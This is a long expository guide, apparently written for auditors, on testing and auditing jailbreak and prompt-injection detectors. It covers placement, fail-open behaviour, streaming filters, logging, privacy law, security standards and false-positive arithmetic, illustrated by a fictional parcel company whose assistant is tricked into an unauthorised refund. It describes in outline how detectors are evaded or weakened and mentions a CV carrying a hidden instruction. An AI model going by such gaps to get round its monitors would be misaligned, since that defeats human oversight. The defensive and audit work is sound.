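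Developers can also call a detector from the application itself. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* describes a software library in which the developer supplies a function to check the prompt, each tool call and its result, and the final output. Checks in the application have access to the most context. A check in the parcel company's application can take into account which customer has logged in, what she ordered and how large a refund she can have, while a detector in a gateway may receive only text.

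The drawback is that the application has to act on the result. According to Google Cloud, when a developer calls Model Armor directly through its API, Model Armor only reports what it found, and the developer's code decides whether to block the message. A bug in that code could let every flagged message through while the detector's log showed nothing wrong. Checks in one application's code also don't cover other applications, or new features whose developers forgot to add the call.

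### In network and browser tools

None of these positions covers an employee who opens ChatGPT in a browser. Cloudflare's *Beyond the ban* (2025) introduced a tool for this case, which was then in beta. A company using the tool routes its employees' web traffic through Cloudflare's network. The tool identifies the chatbot and the user's action, such as sending a prompt, and then extracts the prompt, the response and the conversation's ID. It classifies the prompt with several models, including Prompt Guard 2 for jailbreaks and prompt injection.

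The tool's main purpose is to stop employees from sharing confidential data. An employer could let its HR staff ask a chatbot for personal information and block the same request from engineers. A jailbreak category is also useful, but a flagged employee isn't necessarily doing anything wrong. Ray Canzanese, who directs Netskope's threat research, writes in the Netskope article that he uses the usual jailbreak techniques when a model's guardrails interfere with his security work.

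At launch, Cloudflare's tool supported the web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, so it missed other chatbots and AI features embedded in office software. A network tool also can't inspect what an employee types into a personal phone on a mobile connection. It doesn't protect the parcel company's website assistant either, because customers aren't on the company's network.

### Checking before or after the model answers

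Checking a prompt first keeps an attack away from the model but makes the user wait. Microsoft estimates that each checking point adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. If an agent uses three tools to answer a question, and the company checks the input, the output, every tool call and every tool response, the eight checks add 0.4 to 0.8 seconds.

A gateway can reduce the delay a detector adds by running the detector and the model at the same time. In Writer's documented design, the gateway sends the prompt to both, waits for the detector's verdict, optionally checks the output and then returns the reply. If the model takes 2 seconds and the detector takes 0.1, the user waits about 2 seconds instead of 2.1. However, the company still pays for the answers it blocks, and the model has already processed the attack. Processing the attack is a bigger problem if the model can use tools before the gateway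 has the verdict.

Checking the output can catch attacks that a prompt check misses, but it is harder when replies are streamed to users as the model writes them. By default, Azure, Microsoft's cloud, holds back pieces of the reply until the filter has checked them, so the text arrives slowly and in chunks. AI SDK's troubleshooting page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* includes a fix from users, which is to switch the output filter to "asynchronous". In *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user who made this change reported that replies then came at "lightning speed".

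The asynchronous filter can let text reach the user before the check has finished. A developer who changes the setting to fix a slow chatbot may not realise that this weakens a security control, and the security team may not know about the change. The auditor should therefore ask for this setting by name. Kong warns that its own gateway may also briefly show unsafe text from a streamed reply before cutting it off.

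Companies can also review conversations hours or days later. This doesn't delay the assistant's replies, so they can use a slow, expensive model that reads whole conversations. But the review may come too late for some harms. The parcel company can reverse an unauthorised refund the next day, but it can't recall a screenshot of its assistant swearing at a customer.

### Block, rewrite, flag or escalate

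When a detector finds something, the software can block the message, rewrite it, let it through with a flag, or pass the decision to a person. The choice between blocking and flagging is often a single setting. Microsoft calls the options "annotate and block" and "annotate", while Google calls them "inspect and block" and "inspect only". Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends starting with "inspect only", studying the logs, adjusting the thresholds and then blocking. This is sensible advice, but a company can easily forget to begin blocking, and an auditor may then find a detector that has been on for a year without stopping a message. If the company also left Google's logging service off, "inspect only" produced no useful information either.

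Rewriting works best when the software can identify exactly what to remove, such as a card number. Removing a jailbreak from a message while leaving a sensible question is harder. For documents, Microsoft's Spotlighting feature re-encodes the text so that the model treats it as less trustworthy than the user's instructions. The encoded text is longer, so it costs more to process, and the model's replies occasionally mention the encoding, which can confuse users. Spotlighting is off by default, and Microsoft doesn't support it for agents.

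Escalation to a person makes most sense when the assistant is about to take an action. With Pydantic's library, a check can hold a tool call until somebody approves it. The parcel company could let its assistant answer a doubtful message but require an employee's approval for any refund in the same conversation. A false positive would then delay one refund, and the customer could still ask where her parcel was. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a non-profit that publishes security standards, also lists milder responses, such as slowing down a session or watching an account more closely.

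The confusing threshold labels that Unit 42 described appear here too. At the "High" setting, Google Cloud's Model Armor flags content only when its confidence is very high. Microsoft's descriptions of its settings for violent and other harmful content appear to be backwards. Microsoft calls "Low" the least restrictive, though it flags the most content, and "High" the most restrictive, though it flags only the worst. Sending a test message at each level would show what it flags faster than reading the documentation.

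### When the detector doesn't answer

A detector sometimes times out or crashes. The software then either fails open, letting the message through unchecked, or fails closed, blocking it.

Azure's content filter fails open, meaning that if the filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The reply comes back with status code 200, the usual code for success, and the only sign of trouble is an error message inside the filter results, so a company that monitors only status codes won't notice. Microsoft advises developers to check for the error, and an auditor should ask whether the company's developers do.

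Other products let the company choose what happens when a check fails. By default, the LiteLLM gateway blocks attachments it can't scan, such as those over Model Armor's 4-megabyte limit, but one setting lets them through. Pulumi's sample configuration for another gateway has separate settings for the timeout, whether to stop on an error and whether to log blocked content. If one of the models in Cloudflare's tool fails because of a capacity limit, the tool looks for similar past prompts and may reuse their categories. The log should distinguish these reused categories from ones the model assigned to the prompt itself.

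Quotas can also cause failures. By default, Model Armor accepts 1,200 requests per minute for each project, according to Google Cloud. If the parcel company checks both the prompt and the reply, the quota covers 600 exchanges per minute. The company might get more than that in the week before Christmas, and Model Armor would return errors for the excess requests. Google recommends retrying and asking for a quota 20% to 30% above the expected peak. If the retries fail, the company's own code determines whether customers get an unchecked answer or none.

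Random outages barely reduce the overall detection rate. If a detector catches 80% of the attacks it scans, and 0.1% of attacks arrive while it is down, the company still catches 0.8 × 0.999, or about 79.9%. This assumes that outages are unrelated to attacks. If the detector fails on certain messages, such as those with large attachments, one kind of input can go unchecked all year. Failing closed on such messages is usually worth the inconvenience. The parcel company might reasonably fail open for questions about delivery times and fail closed for anything that could lead to a refund.

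### From a flagged prompt to a new threshold

Suppose a customer asks the parcel company's assistant to ignore its refund rules. The company's application code runs Prompt Guard 2 with a threshold of 0.5. The customer and all the numbers that follow are made up.

The detector scores the message 0.90, so the application blocks it and writes a log entry with the time, account, session, score, threshold, detector version and action. Within a minute, the entry reaches the company's SIEM (security information and event management) system, where the security team collects and searches its logs.

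The SIEM has a rule that raises an alert when a blocked message comes from an account that has received a refund in the past hour, as this one has. It doesn't raise an alert for every blocked message, because the analysts would soon stop reading them. This alert contains an ID, the reason, a severity level and a link to the conversation.

An analyst opens the conversation and finds three earlier messages from the customer that scored 0.22, 0.43 and 0.47, all below the threshold. After the third, the assistant issued a €40 refund that broke the company's rules, so the blocked message was an attempt to repeat an attack that had already worked. If the company had logged only flagged messages, the analyst would have seen one successful block and probably closed the case.

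She labels the alert a real attack and opens an incident record. The record lists the messages, the refund, the time of each decision and who made it. She also puts a hold on the relevant logs to prevent their scheduled deletion. The finance team reverses the refund.

The security team then considers lowering the threshold to 0.4. It applies the new threshold to the scores of the previous month's 40,000 messages and finds that the detector would have flagged 150 more. Employees read all 150 and judge 6 to be attacks and 144 harmless. Blocking them all would stop 24 harmless messages for each attack. The team decides to keep blocking at 0.5 and to add a second threshold at 0.4, above which any refund needs an employee's approval. It records the change, the test results, the date and the approving manager's name.

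Microsoft offers a ready-made version of the earlier steps, in which Defender for Cloud raises alerts for jailbreak attempts that Prompt Shields detects. Analysts can then investigate these alerts alongside related ones in Defender XDR. Jeffrey Appel, who writes about Microsoft's security products, tried this with two prompts. A simple question about the assistant's instructions raised no alert, but an attempt to override them raised one and created an incident with the prompt attached. His test shows that the chain works, but two prompts are too few to estimate error rates.

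Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists one alert for jailbreak attempts that Prompt Shields blocked and another for attempts that it detected but didn't block because of the filter's settings or low confidence. Both have medium severity, so an analyst who sorts by severity will see attacks that reached the model mixed with attacks that didn't. A SIEM rule that raises the priority of unblocked attempts can fix this.

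The chain can also fail without anyone noticing. Microsoft's *Overview* of Defender warns that turning off Azure's content filtering can also stop Defender's prompt-based alerts, which depend on it. The company can test the chain by sending a harmless attack and waiting for the alert. In a Microsoft workshop, participants do this with a jailbreak attempt, a simulated phishing link and a simulated suspicious client program, then investigate the three alerts.

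There are few independent accounts of how well these systems work in daily use. Icertis, a contract-management software company that doesn't sell a detector, describes Defender for Cloud as its first line of defence against AI-related threats and says the alerts help its security analysts. But the account is a testimonial on a Microsoft blog and gives no figures for alerts, false positives or incidents, so it shows little more than that Icertis uses the product.

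### What the log needs to contain

An auditor usually arrives months after the events, so she can test only what somebody decided to record. OWASP recommends logging the context of the request, the processing and the response, along with changes to models, prompts and safeguards. For an audit of a jailbreak detector, the log should include these fields:

| Fields | What the auditor can do with them |
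|---|---|
| Time, request ID, session ID and account ID | Put a conversation in order and link it to alerts |
| Application, route and checking point | Find traffic that skipped a detector |
| Origin of the text: user, document or tool, with a document ID and version | Trace an indirect injection to its source |
| Detector version, threshold and guardrail configuration for that request | Repeat the decision and separate results from before and after a change |
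| Score and verdict for every message, flagged or not | Recalculate flags at another threshold and find near misses |
| Amount of text scanned, errors and timeouts | Count messages that passed unchecked or partly checked |
| Action taken by the software | Distinguish blocked messages from flagged ones that reached the model |
| Model version, system prompt version and final reply | Work out whether the detector or the model stopped an attack |
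| Tool calls, their arguments and any human approval | Determine whether an attack had consequences |
| Analyst's label, reason and time of decision, with the incident number | Check whether anyone acted on the alerts |
| Changes to settings, with the author and approver | Establish which settings applied on a given day |

Companies are most likely to leave out log entries for unflagged messages, since these make up nearly all the traffic. Without them, the auditor can't look for missed attacks or calculate what share of messages the detector flagged. The session ID is particularly important with Model Armor, Google Cloud's detector, which judges each prompt and response separately. Only the company's own log can connect a series of messages that look harmless individually.

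An application often calls the model through a single service account, so the model service's log shows the same account ID for every user's messages. According to Microsoft, Purview, its tool for auditing and protecting data, can apply data security policies to a user's prompts only if the application passes on a token that identifies the user.

The auditor also has to trust that nobody altered the log. OWASP recommends storage that an agent can't modify, and describes a way to detect changes. For each event, the software computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the input, the output and the context, including the model version. It signs the hash and gets a time stamp from an independent service. If someone later edits the entry, it no longer matches the hash. But this method can't detect messages that the software never logged, so the auditor still needs to compare the number of entries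 with an independent count.

### Personal data and secrets in the log

A complete prompt log contains everything people have told the assistant. The parcel company's customers type in their names, addresses and complaints about neighbours. Employees may be even less careful. Cloudflare cites a survey in which nearly half of employees admitted to entering confidential company information into public AI tools. An attacker might find it easier to steal the company's secrets from the prompt log than from the systems they came from.

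Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Network security can be a legitimate purpose, but the processing has to be necessary and proportionate, so the possibility of a future audit is a weak reason to keep every customer's messages indefinitely. The company should decide which fields the audit needs and write down why.

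A company can often leave the text of prompts out of its detector logs. For documents that an assistant retrieves, OWASP recommends logging IDs and hashes, because a log of the full text could itself leak the information. This partly works for prompts too. If the log records each message's score, the threshold and a hash, an auditor can calculate how many messages the detector would have flagged at another threshold, and can check whether a given text matches the logged message. But she can't tell from a hash whether a message was an attack, so somebody still has to read some of the messages. Removing names and card numbers before storing those messages reduces the harm from a leak, though redaction software makes mistakes and may remove part of an attack.

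Monitoring employees raises further problems, because they can't easily refuse. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an employee's messages on a work chat account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy. Among other things, they hadn't established whether the employer had told him beforehand how far the monitoring would go, or whether it could have used less intrusive methods. National rules can add further requirements. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say when a company introduces technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour. A company that installs a tool like Cloudflare's should therefore tell its staff what the tool records, limit who can read the prompts, and avoid disciplining people automatically because of a jailbreak alert.

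Most security staff can work with scores and metadata, and an analyst can get access to the full text of a conversation when an alert gives her a reason to open it. The system should log each access too. Cloudflare encrypts captured prompts and responses with a public key that the customer supplies, so Cloudflare can't read them. This moves the risk to the customer, whose auditor should ask who holds the matching private key and what happens to the evidence if that person loses it.

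Privacy and auditing conflict most directly over how long a company keeps prompts. If an audit covers January to December and the auditor starts work the following February, a company that deletes prompts after 30 days will have none left from the audited period. A company that keeps everything for two years will have them, but it must protect and justify a much larger store of personal data. Old logs can also be used in litigation. Netskope describes a Delaware case in which a chief executive's ChatGPT logs helped to prove that he had intended to breach a contract.

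Suppliers may keep copies of prompts and outputs that the company doesn't control. Google Cloud stores no content from Model Armor's checks unless the customer turns on logging, while Netskope reports that in June 2026 Anthropic was keeping all prompts and outputs from its Fable model for 30 days. An auditor who asks only about the company's own log could miss a supplier's copy or wrongly assume that one exists.

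A practical compromise is to keep different parts of the log for different periods. The parcel company might keep full messages for 30 days, scores and other metadata for 18 months, and messages from an incident until the case is closed. Each month, before the messages are deleted, trained reviewers could label a sample and save the labels with the scores. The auditor would then have evidence from the whole year without having a year's worth of customers' messages. She couldn't check the reviewers' labels against deleted messages, so it would help if the company let her observe a monthly review or kept a small redacted sample for her. The retention periods must also meet any legal minimums for record-keeping, such as those in the EU AI Act.

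## What do standards and laws ask for?

An auditor can ask whether a control exists, whether it operated throughout the audit period, and whether it reduces the risk. At the parcel company, a screenshot of the guardrail settings shows that the detector existed on the day of the screenshot. Log entries from every week of the year, with the threshold and version, show that it kept running. To find out whether the detector reduces the risk, the auditor needs test attacks or a labelled sample of real messages.

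A detector that does well on one question may do poorly on another. Suppose a detector catches 80% of attacks when it is on, but an engineer mistakenly leaves it off for three months. If attacks arrive evenly over the year, it catches 0.8 × 9/12, or 60% of them. Another detector runs every day and catches 50%, so its log looks better even though it catches fewer attacks.

Standards tend to be clearer about having and running a control than about how many attacks it has to catch. Auditors judge a control's "operating effectiveness" against its written description, so the term can hide how many attacks a detector misses. If the parcel company writes "the detector scans every customer message", a detector that scans every message but misses half the attacks has operated effectively.

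### AIUC-1

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, is unusually specific about jailbreak detection. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a US start-up that also arranges insurance for agents. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the release of 15 July 2026. Under each requirement, AIUC lists what a company "should" do and what it "may" do. Three requirements bear directly on detectors:

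| Requirement | Should | May |
|---|---|---|
| B001: third-party testing of adversarial robustness | Test at least quarterly, for example with jailbreaks and prompt injections; assign owners and deadlines for fixes | Combine the tests with wider security testing |
| B002: detect adversarial input | Set up detection and alerts; log suspected attacks and the response; review detection every quarter | Detect attacks before the model processes them; send flagged inputs to the SIEM |
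| B005: real-time input filtering | Filter inputs before they reach the model, for example with thresholds that depend on the type and severity of risk | Log flagged prompts; explain the thresholds; measure false positives and false negatives |

B005 deals with whether a filter exists, B002 mostly with whether someone keeps detection running, and B001 with whether the system withstands attack. None sets a minimum detection rate. Measuring the filter's errors is optional, so a company could meet B005 with a filter whose detection rate nobody knows.

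The quarterly tests under B001 only partly fill this gap, because they measure the whole system. Suppose testers send 100 jailbreaks. The detector flags 40, the model refuses 57 of the other 60, and 3 succeed. The system has resisted 97% of the attacks, even though the detector caught only 40%. If the next version of the model refuses only 80% of the attacks that reach it, 12 will succeed. If the detector had caught 80 of the 100 jailbreaks, only 4 would. The testers therefore need to record which layer stopped each attack.

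Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that the automated tests use more than 5,000 scenarios, many of them versions of the same attack, and that AIUC-1 leaves the details of testing to the auditor and the company. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it benefits when companies pursue the certificate. But it sensibly points out that the number of scenarios matters less than whether they fit the agent's tools and permissions.

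AIUC-1 also covers changes to the detector. A company should list the changes that need approval, including adding or removing guardrails and any change that shifts performance in its tests by, for example, 10%. In the earlier example, the parcel company would need a manager's approval to raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, because that cut the detection rate from 80% to 50%. The auditor can compare the dates of threshold changes in the log with the approval dates.

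Some protections in AIUC-1 don't depend on detection. In AIUC's example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, the company's evidence is its tool permissions, transaction limits and tool-call records, plus an independent test of whether the agent can be pushed beyond its authority. A €50 limit on refunds works whether or not the detector flags the customer's message as an attack.

### OWASP and MITRE

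OWASP publishes several easily confused texts on AI. The best known is its Top 10, which ranks the main risks to applications built on LLMs. The latest edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), is dated 3 August 2026 on OWASP's website. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Excessive agency means giving a system more freedom to act than it needs.

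The Top 10 gives a company a good reason to have a detector, but a company can't really comply with a list of risks, so an auditor who reads "aligned with the OWASP Top 10" in a control description learns almost nothing about the control. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, also sees limits to detection. He argues in a press release from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) that companies should assume AI will sometimes be fooled and put enforceable controls around what it can access and do.

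OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is closer to an audit checklist. Each requirement has a level from 1 to 3, and OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least level 2. OWASP also suggests using the requirements in audits, penetration tests and procurement, so the parcel company could write them into its contract with a detector supplier. According to LRQA, an assurance company, the 12 chapters of version 1.0 include input validation, adversarial robustness and monitoring.

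An anonymous blog post, *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (April 2026), lists screening for prompt injection as requirement 2.1.1, in level 1. If that is right, even a low-risk assistant needs some kind of detector. The post may be out of date, so an auditor should take the number and wording from OWASP's repository. A verification covers the system only as it was on the day of the check, and a company that passes in March may have changed the settings by June.

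OWASP's AI Exchange, the online guide that recommends many of the log fields described earlier, is advisory. OWASP suggests that companies define criteria for suspicious patterns for each risk they monitor, and lists what their logs "may" include. It also warns that an agent's stated reasoning is model output and doesn't necessarily reflect its internal computation, which matters when deciding what counts as evidence. AIUC likewise prefers records of inputs, tool calls and approvals to the agent's explanation of its actions.

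MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS lists jailbreaks and prompt injection as separate techniques, distinguishes direct from indirect injection and includes guardrails among the mitigations. It doesn't require companies to do anything and has no pass mark, but an auditor can use it to plan tests. If she labels each test attack with its ATLAS technique, she can see which techniques nobody has tested, such as indirect injection.

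### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001, NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance

Many business customers ask their suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm assesses the supplier's controls. The criteria come from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and cover security in general terms. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

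The company writes its own description of each control, and the auditor tests the control against that description. Suppose the parcel company's description is "an analyst reviews every jailbreak alert within one working day". The auditor picks 25 alerts from different months and checks when an analyst reviewed each one. This is good evidence that the team was reading its alerts all year, but it doesn't help her find missed attacks.

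The company could instead write "each quarter, the detector catches at least 80% of a set of 500 test attacks and flags no more than 1% of harmless messages". The auditor would then have to test that. A SOC 2 report can therefore cover a detector's error rates, but only if the company chooses to set a target that it might miss.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to govern its use of AI. Its annex includes controls on testing, monitoring and event logs, and the organisation has to justify leaving any of them out. At the parcel company, a certification auditor would check whether anyone had identified abuse of the assistant as a risk, chosen a response and reviewed it. Mindgard points out that the certificate covers the organisation's process and does not involve testing any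 particular agent.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and NIST doesn't certify companies against it. Its 2024 companion document, the *Generative AI Profile*, suggests red teaming for prompt injection and choosing metrics for how well security measures work. These suggestions address whether a detector reduces the risk, but the company chooses the attacks and metrics. OWASP presents AISVS as a source of the testable technical controls that NIST's framework refers to.

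NIST has also started adapting its cybersecurity guidance to AI. In December 2025, it published a preliminary draft of an AI profile for its Cybersecurity Framework. Earlier that year, it proposed control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. The catalogue leaves many values for each organisation to fill in, such as how often to review a log. An overlay can set these values for everyone who uses it, so it would be a natural place to specify a minimum testing frequency or even a detection rate.

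The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a set of AI controls in 18 domains, with separate guidance for different kinds of company. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) is for companies that develop models. The parcel company only builds an application on somebody else's model, so its auditor would use the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*. These guidelines tell the auditor to check whether the audit scope explicitly includes AI, whether the company audits AI components during release cycles or separately, and whether the audit covers input and output validation.

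These checks could reveal that the internal audit team has never looked at the assistant, but they don't measure how well the assistant validates inputs. The Cloud Security Alliance's version for developers, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, tells auditors to make sure that audit policies cover automated model updates. The parcel company could ask its supplier about this, because an update can change which attacks the model refuses.

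### Minimum detection rates and test methods

The table sorts these texts by the three questions. "Partly" means a text addresses the question but leaves important choices to the company or its auditor.

| Text | Does a detector exist? | Did it operate throughout the period? | Does it reduce the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Yes, through detection and input filtering | Partly, through logs and quarterly reviews | Partly, through quarterly attacks on the whole system |
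| OWASP Top 10 | No; it explains why a company might need one | No | No |
| AISVS | Yes, if the April 2026 account of requirement 2.1.1 still holds | Only if the company repeats the verification | Partly, through the chapter on adversarial robustness |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Advice only | Advice on logs | Advice only |
| MITRE ATLAS | No; it lists guardrails as a mitigation | No | No, but it helps to plan tests |
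| SOC 2 Type 2 | If the company lists the detector as a control | Yes | Only if the company sets a target |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | If the company's risk assessment leads to one | Partly, through monitoring and reviews | Partly, by the company's own criteria |
| NIST's *Generative AI Profile* | Suggestions only | Suggestions on monitoring | Suggests red teaming and metrics |
| Cloud Security Alliance controls | Partly, through input and output validation | Partly, through regular audits | Depends on the tests the auditor chooses |

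Like the three AIUC-1 requirements, SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's *Generative AI Profile* set no minimum detection rate. A reasonable argument for omitting one is that detection rates vary so much between test sets, as NVIDIA's results for its random forest showed, that a minimum means little unless the standard also specifies the attacks used in testing. But if the standard published those attacks, suppliers could train their detectors on them, which would raise scores without improving security much.

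A standard could require each company to choose a target detection rate, explain it, and have an outside tester use unpublished attacks to check whether the detector meets it. Companies would then have to measure their detection rates without the standard setting one target for all of them. AIUC makes a similar recommendation to financial regulators, suggesting that the evidence for high-risk uses might include the test method, acceptance criteria, results and limitations.

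*Large language model security testing method* (2024) classifies attacks on language models, defines metrics and sets out a procedure for testing the model, not a detector. To assess a detector with it, an auditor would have to run the attacks with the detector on and off, or record separately which attacks the detector flags.

Other standards require testing without specifying a score. One is EN 304 223, an AI security standard from the European standards body ETSI. According to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, it requires security testing before a system's release and expects the operator to test again before deployment. HackerOne sells security testing, but the second test makes sense because the operator's tools and settings may differ from the developer's. The Australian government's standard for its own agencies, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28*, says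 that agencies "must" test safety measures with incorrect or harmful inputs but only "should" carry out red teaming, so an agency could apparently meet the mandatory part with a few crude test messages.

### The EU AI Act

Unlike voluntary standards, the EU AI Act is binding on the companies it applies to. Its requirements on robustness, cybersecurity and logs cover high-risk systems, which include AI for screening job applications. The parcel company's delivery assistant is probably not high-risk, and the company's main duty under the Act is to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI. If the company also used an LLM to score drivers' CVs, that system would generally be high-risk. A candidate could attack it with a hidden instruction of the kind David C described.

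Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness (resistance to errors and faults) and cybersecurity (resistance to people who try to exploit its vulnerabilities). Where appropriate, the system needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks, including inputs designed to make the model make mistakes. The hidden line in a CV is arguably such an input, although the article doesn't mention prompt injection. A jailbreak detector is one possible measure, but the Act doesn't require one or specify a detection rate.

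The Act leaves much of the technical detail to later standards and requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and the corresponding rules for general-purpose models. In practice, the word "appropriate" is hard for an auditor to apply. She can report that the CV scorer's detector missed 30% of her test attacks, but the Act sets no threshold for whether that is acceptable.

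High-risk systems must also be able to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The retention plan described earlier, which deletes most full messages after 30 days, might not meet this requirement for the CV scorer, depending on whether the events that the system must record include any of the deleted text.

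These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed them, according to ISMS.online's *The EU AI Act August 2026 Deadline Has Been Delayed*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery. An auditor who reviews the CV scorer in 2026 can therefore report how ready it is for Article 15, but cannot report a breach.

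The parcel company's duties under the Act depend on how it gets its CV scorer. If it buys a finished product, it is a deployer, and the supplier, as the provider, is responsible for meeting Article 15. The parcel company has to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and report serious problems. If the instructions require an injection filter to stay on, turning it off could breach the company's duties. The auditor should compare the system's settings with those instructions.

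If the company builds the scorer on a rented model and puts it into service under its own name, it becomes the provider and must meet Article 15 itself. The same applies if it turns a general-purpose assistant into a CV scorer. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, the assistant's original provider must then give the company the technical documentation needed for the conformity assessment, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted access for testing.

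This could help an auditor a lot, since suppliers often say little about their detectors' weaknesses. But the original provider does not have to provide any of it if it has expressly prohibited anyone from turning the system into a high-risk one. The parcel company should therefore read the supplier's terms before starting the project.

Providers of high-risk systems also need a plan for monitoring them after release, and a detector's log would be useful for that monitoring. Steptoe reports that the amendments replaced a proposed mandatory template for the plan with guidance, which the Commission must issue by 2 September 2027. That is only three months before the rules on recruitment systems apply.

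### Arguments for and against certification

Supporters of certification argue that it makes companies take responsibility for controls they might otherwise install and forget. For example, a company might forget to switch Google's detector from "inspect only" mode to blocking. Under AIUC-1, the company should review its detection every quarter and give each problem found in testing an owner and a deadline, so somebody would probably notice the mistake.

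Rune Kvist, one of AIUC's founders, told Fortune (2025) that regulation is hard to get right and that AI companies are already walking back voluntary commitments, while insurance can align incentives and evolve with the technology. He compares AIUC-1 to SOC 2, which helped start-ups earn business customers' trust. The newsletter Resilient Cyber praises AIUC-1's testable requirements and regular outside testing, but its author had recently joined the standard's consortium, so the praise isn't independent.

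One objection to certification is that a company may earn it with a detector that is installed but ineffective. myctrl.tools' *Implement real-time input filtering*, a third-party copy of B005 from before the July 2026 release, marks the requirement as optional. It lists a screenshot of the filter's configuration as typical evidence and a report on the filter's performance as supplemental. AIUC's registry is the authority on what is now mandatory, so an auditor should check it before relying on any copy.

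If a screenshot is enough evidence, a company has a reason to set the threshold very high, because customers complain about false positives but nobody complains about missed attacks. The company would still have a filter, a threshold and an evidence file. The quarterly tests should discourage this, but they may not if the model itself refuses most of the attacks.

Critics also object to how many roles AIUC has. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and arranges insurance based on the results. According to Mindgard, the security researcher Zack Korman sees a conflict of interest at each stage. Lenny Zeltser of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies, whose customers paid for their own ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

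AIUC's founders reject the comparison because the company loses money if the agents it insures cause losses. This incentive is real but limited. Mindgard notes that AIUC works on commission for a licensed insurer, so it doesn't bear the full loss. The incentive also applies only to losses that lead to claims, and a jailbreak that costs the parcel company €40 in refunds or produces an embarrassing screenshot would probably never lead to one. Attack success rates for certified and uncertified agents would be better evidence than either side's argument about incentives.

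AIUC itself cautions against equating certification with assurance. It says certification ordinarily shows that something meets specified criteria, while assurance is an evaluation of whether the controls for a particular deployment are suitably designed and working. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If many companies pass the same tests with the same detector, one new attack might work against all of them.

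A certificate can also go out of date. Mindgard reports that AIUC-1 certificates last 12 months, subject to quarterly tests, and that AIUC publishes no procedure for companies that fail a test. A customer who receives a certificate from the parcel company should therefore ask for the date and result of the latest test, the detector version and threshold it used, and the number of attacks the detector itself flagged.

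## What should the audit measure?

An audit has to test the detector at the threshold the company uses and measure its detection rate and false-positive rate. It also has to measure how rare attacks are, how many messages the company receives, and what happens after the detector flags a message or misses an attack, because the two rates alone don't show whether the detector is practical for the company.

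### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose the parcel company's assistant now receives a million prompts a month, of which 1 in 1,000 is an attack. The detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts, so its precision is 900 / 10,890, or about 8%. If an analyst spends three minutes on each alert, the month's alerts take about 545 hours, which is more than three full-time jobs.

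The company could raise the threshold. Suppose the detection rate then falls to 60% and the false-positive rate to 0.1%:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Attacks missed | 100 | 400 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | 8% | 38% |
| Analyst hours per month | 545 | 80 |

The lower threshold catches 300 more attacks but takes 465 more hours of work, or about an hour and a half for each extra attack. That is probably too much if the typical attack gets somebody a €40 refund, but it could be worthwhile if an attack might expose other customers' addresses.

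The company can cut review hours by blocking messages automatically and having analysts read only some of the alerts. But the lower threshold would still block nearly 10,000 harmless messages a month, so the auditor should report the analysts' workload and the number of wrongly blocked messages separately.

Some researchers combine the two kinds of error into one number. Zhang and colleagues, who developed SelfGrader, aim to minimise the sum of the attack success rate and the false-positive rate. The sum weights a percentage point of each rate equally, but at the parcel company one point is 10 successful attacks a month for the first rate and 9,990 harmless messages flagged for the second.

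The right threshold also depends on the volume of traffic. *One Detector Fits All* (2025), a study of detecting malicious software packages, tuned one detector to a false-positive rate of 0.1% for PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and to 10% for a single company. The company still had only 1.24 false alarms a day, which an engineer could review in a few minutes. Similarly, a small firm with 200 prompts a day could accept a false-positive rate that would overwhelm the parcel company with false alarms.

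### Base rates from real traffic

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is made up, and precision depends heavily on it. If π is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The same two thresholds give very different results at other base rates:

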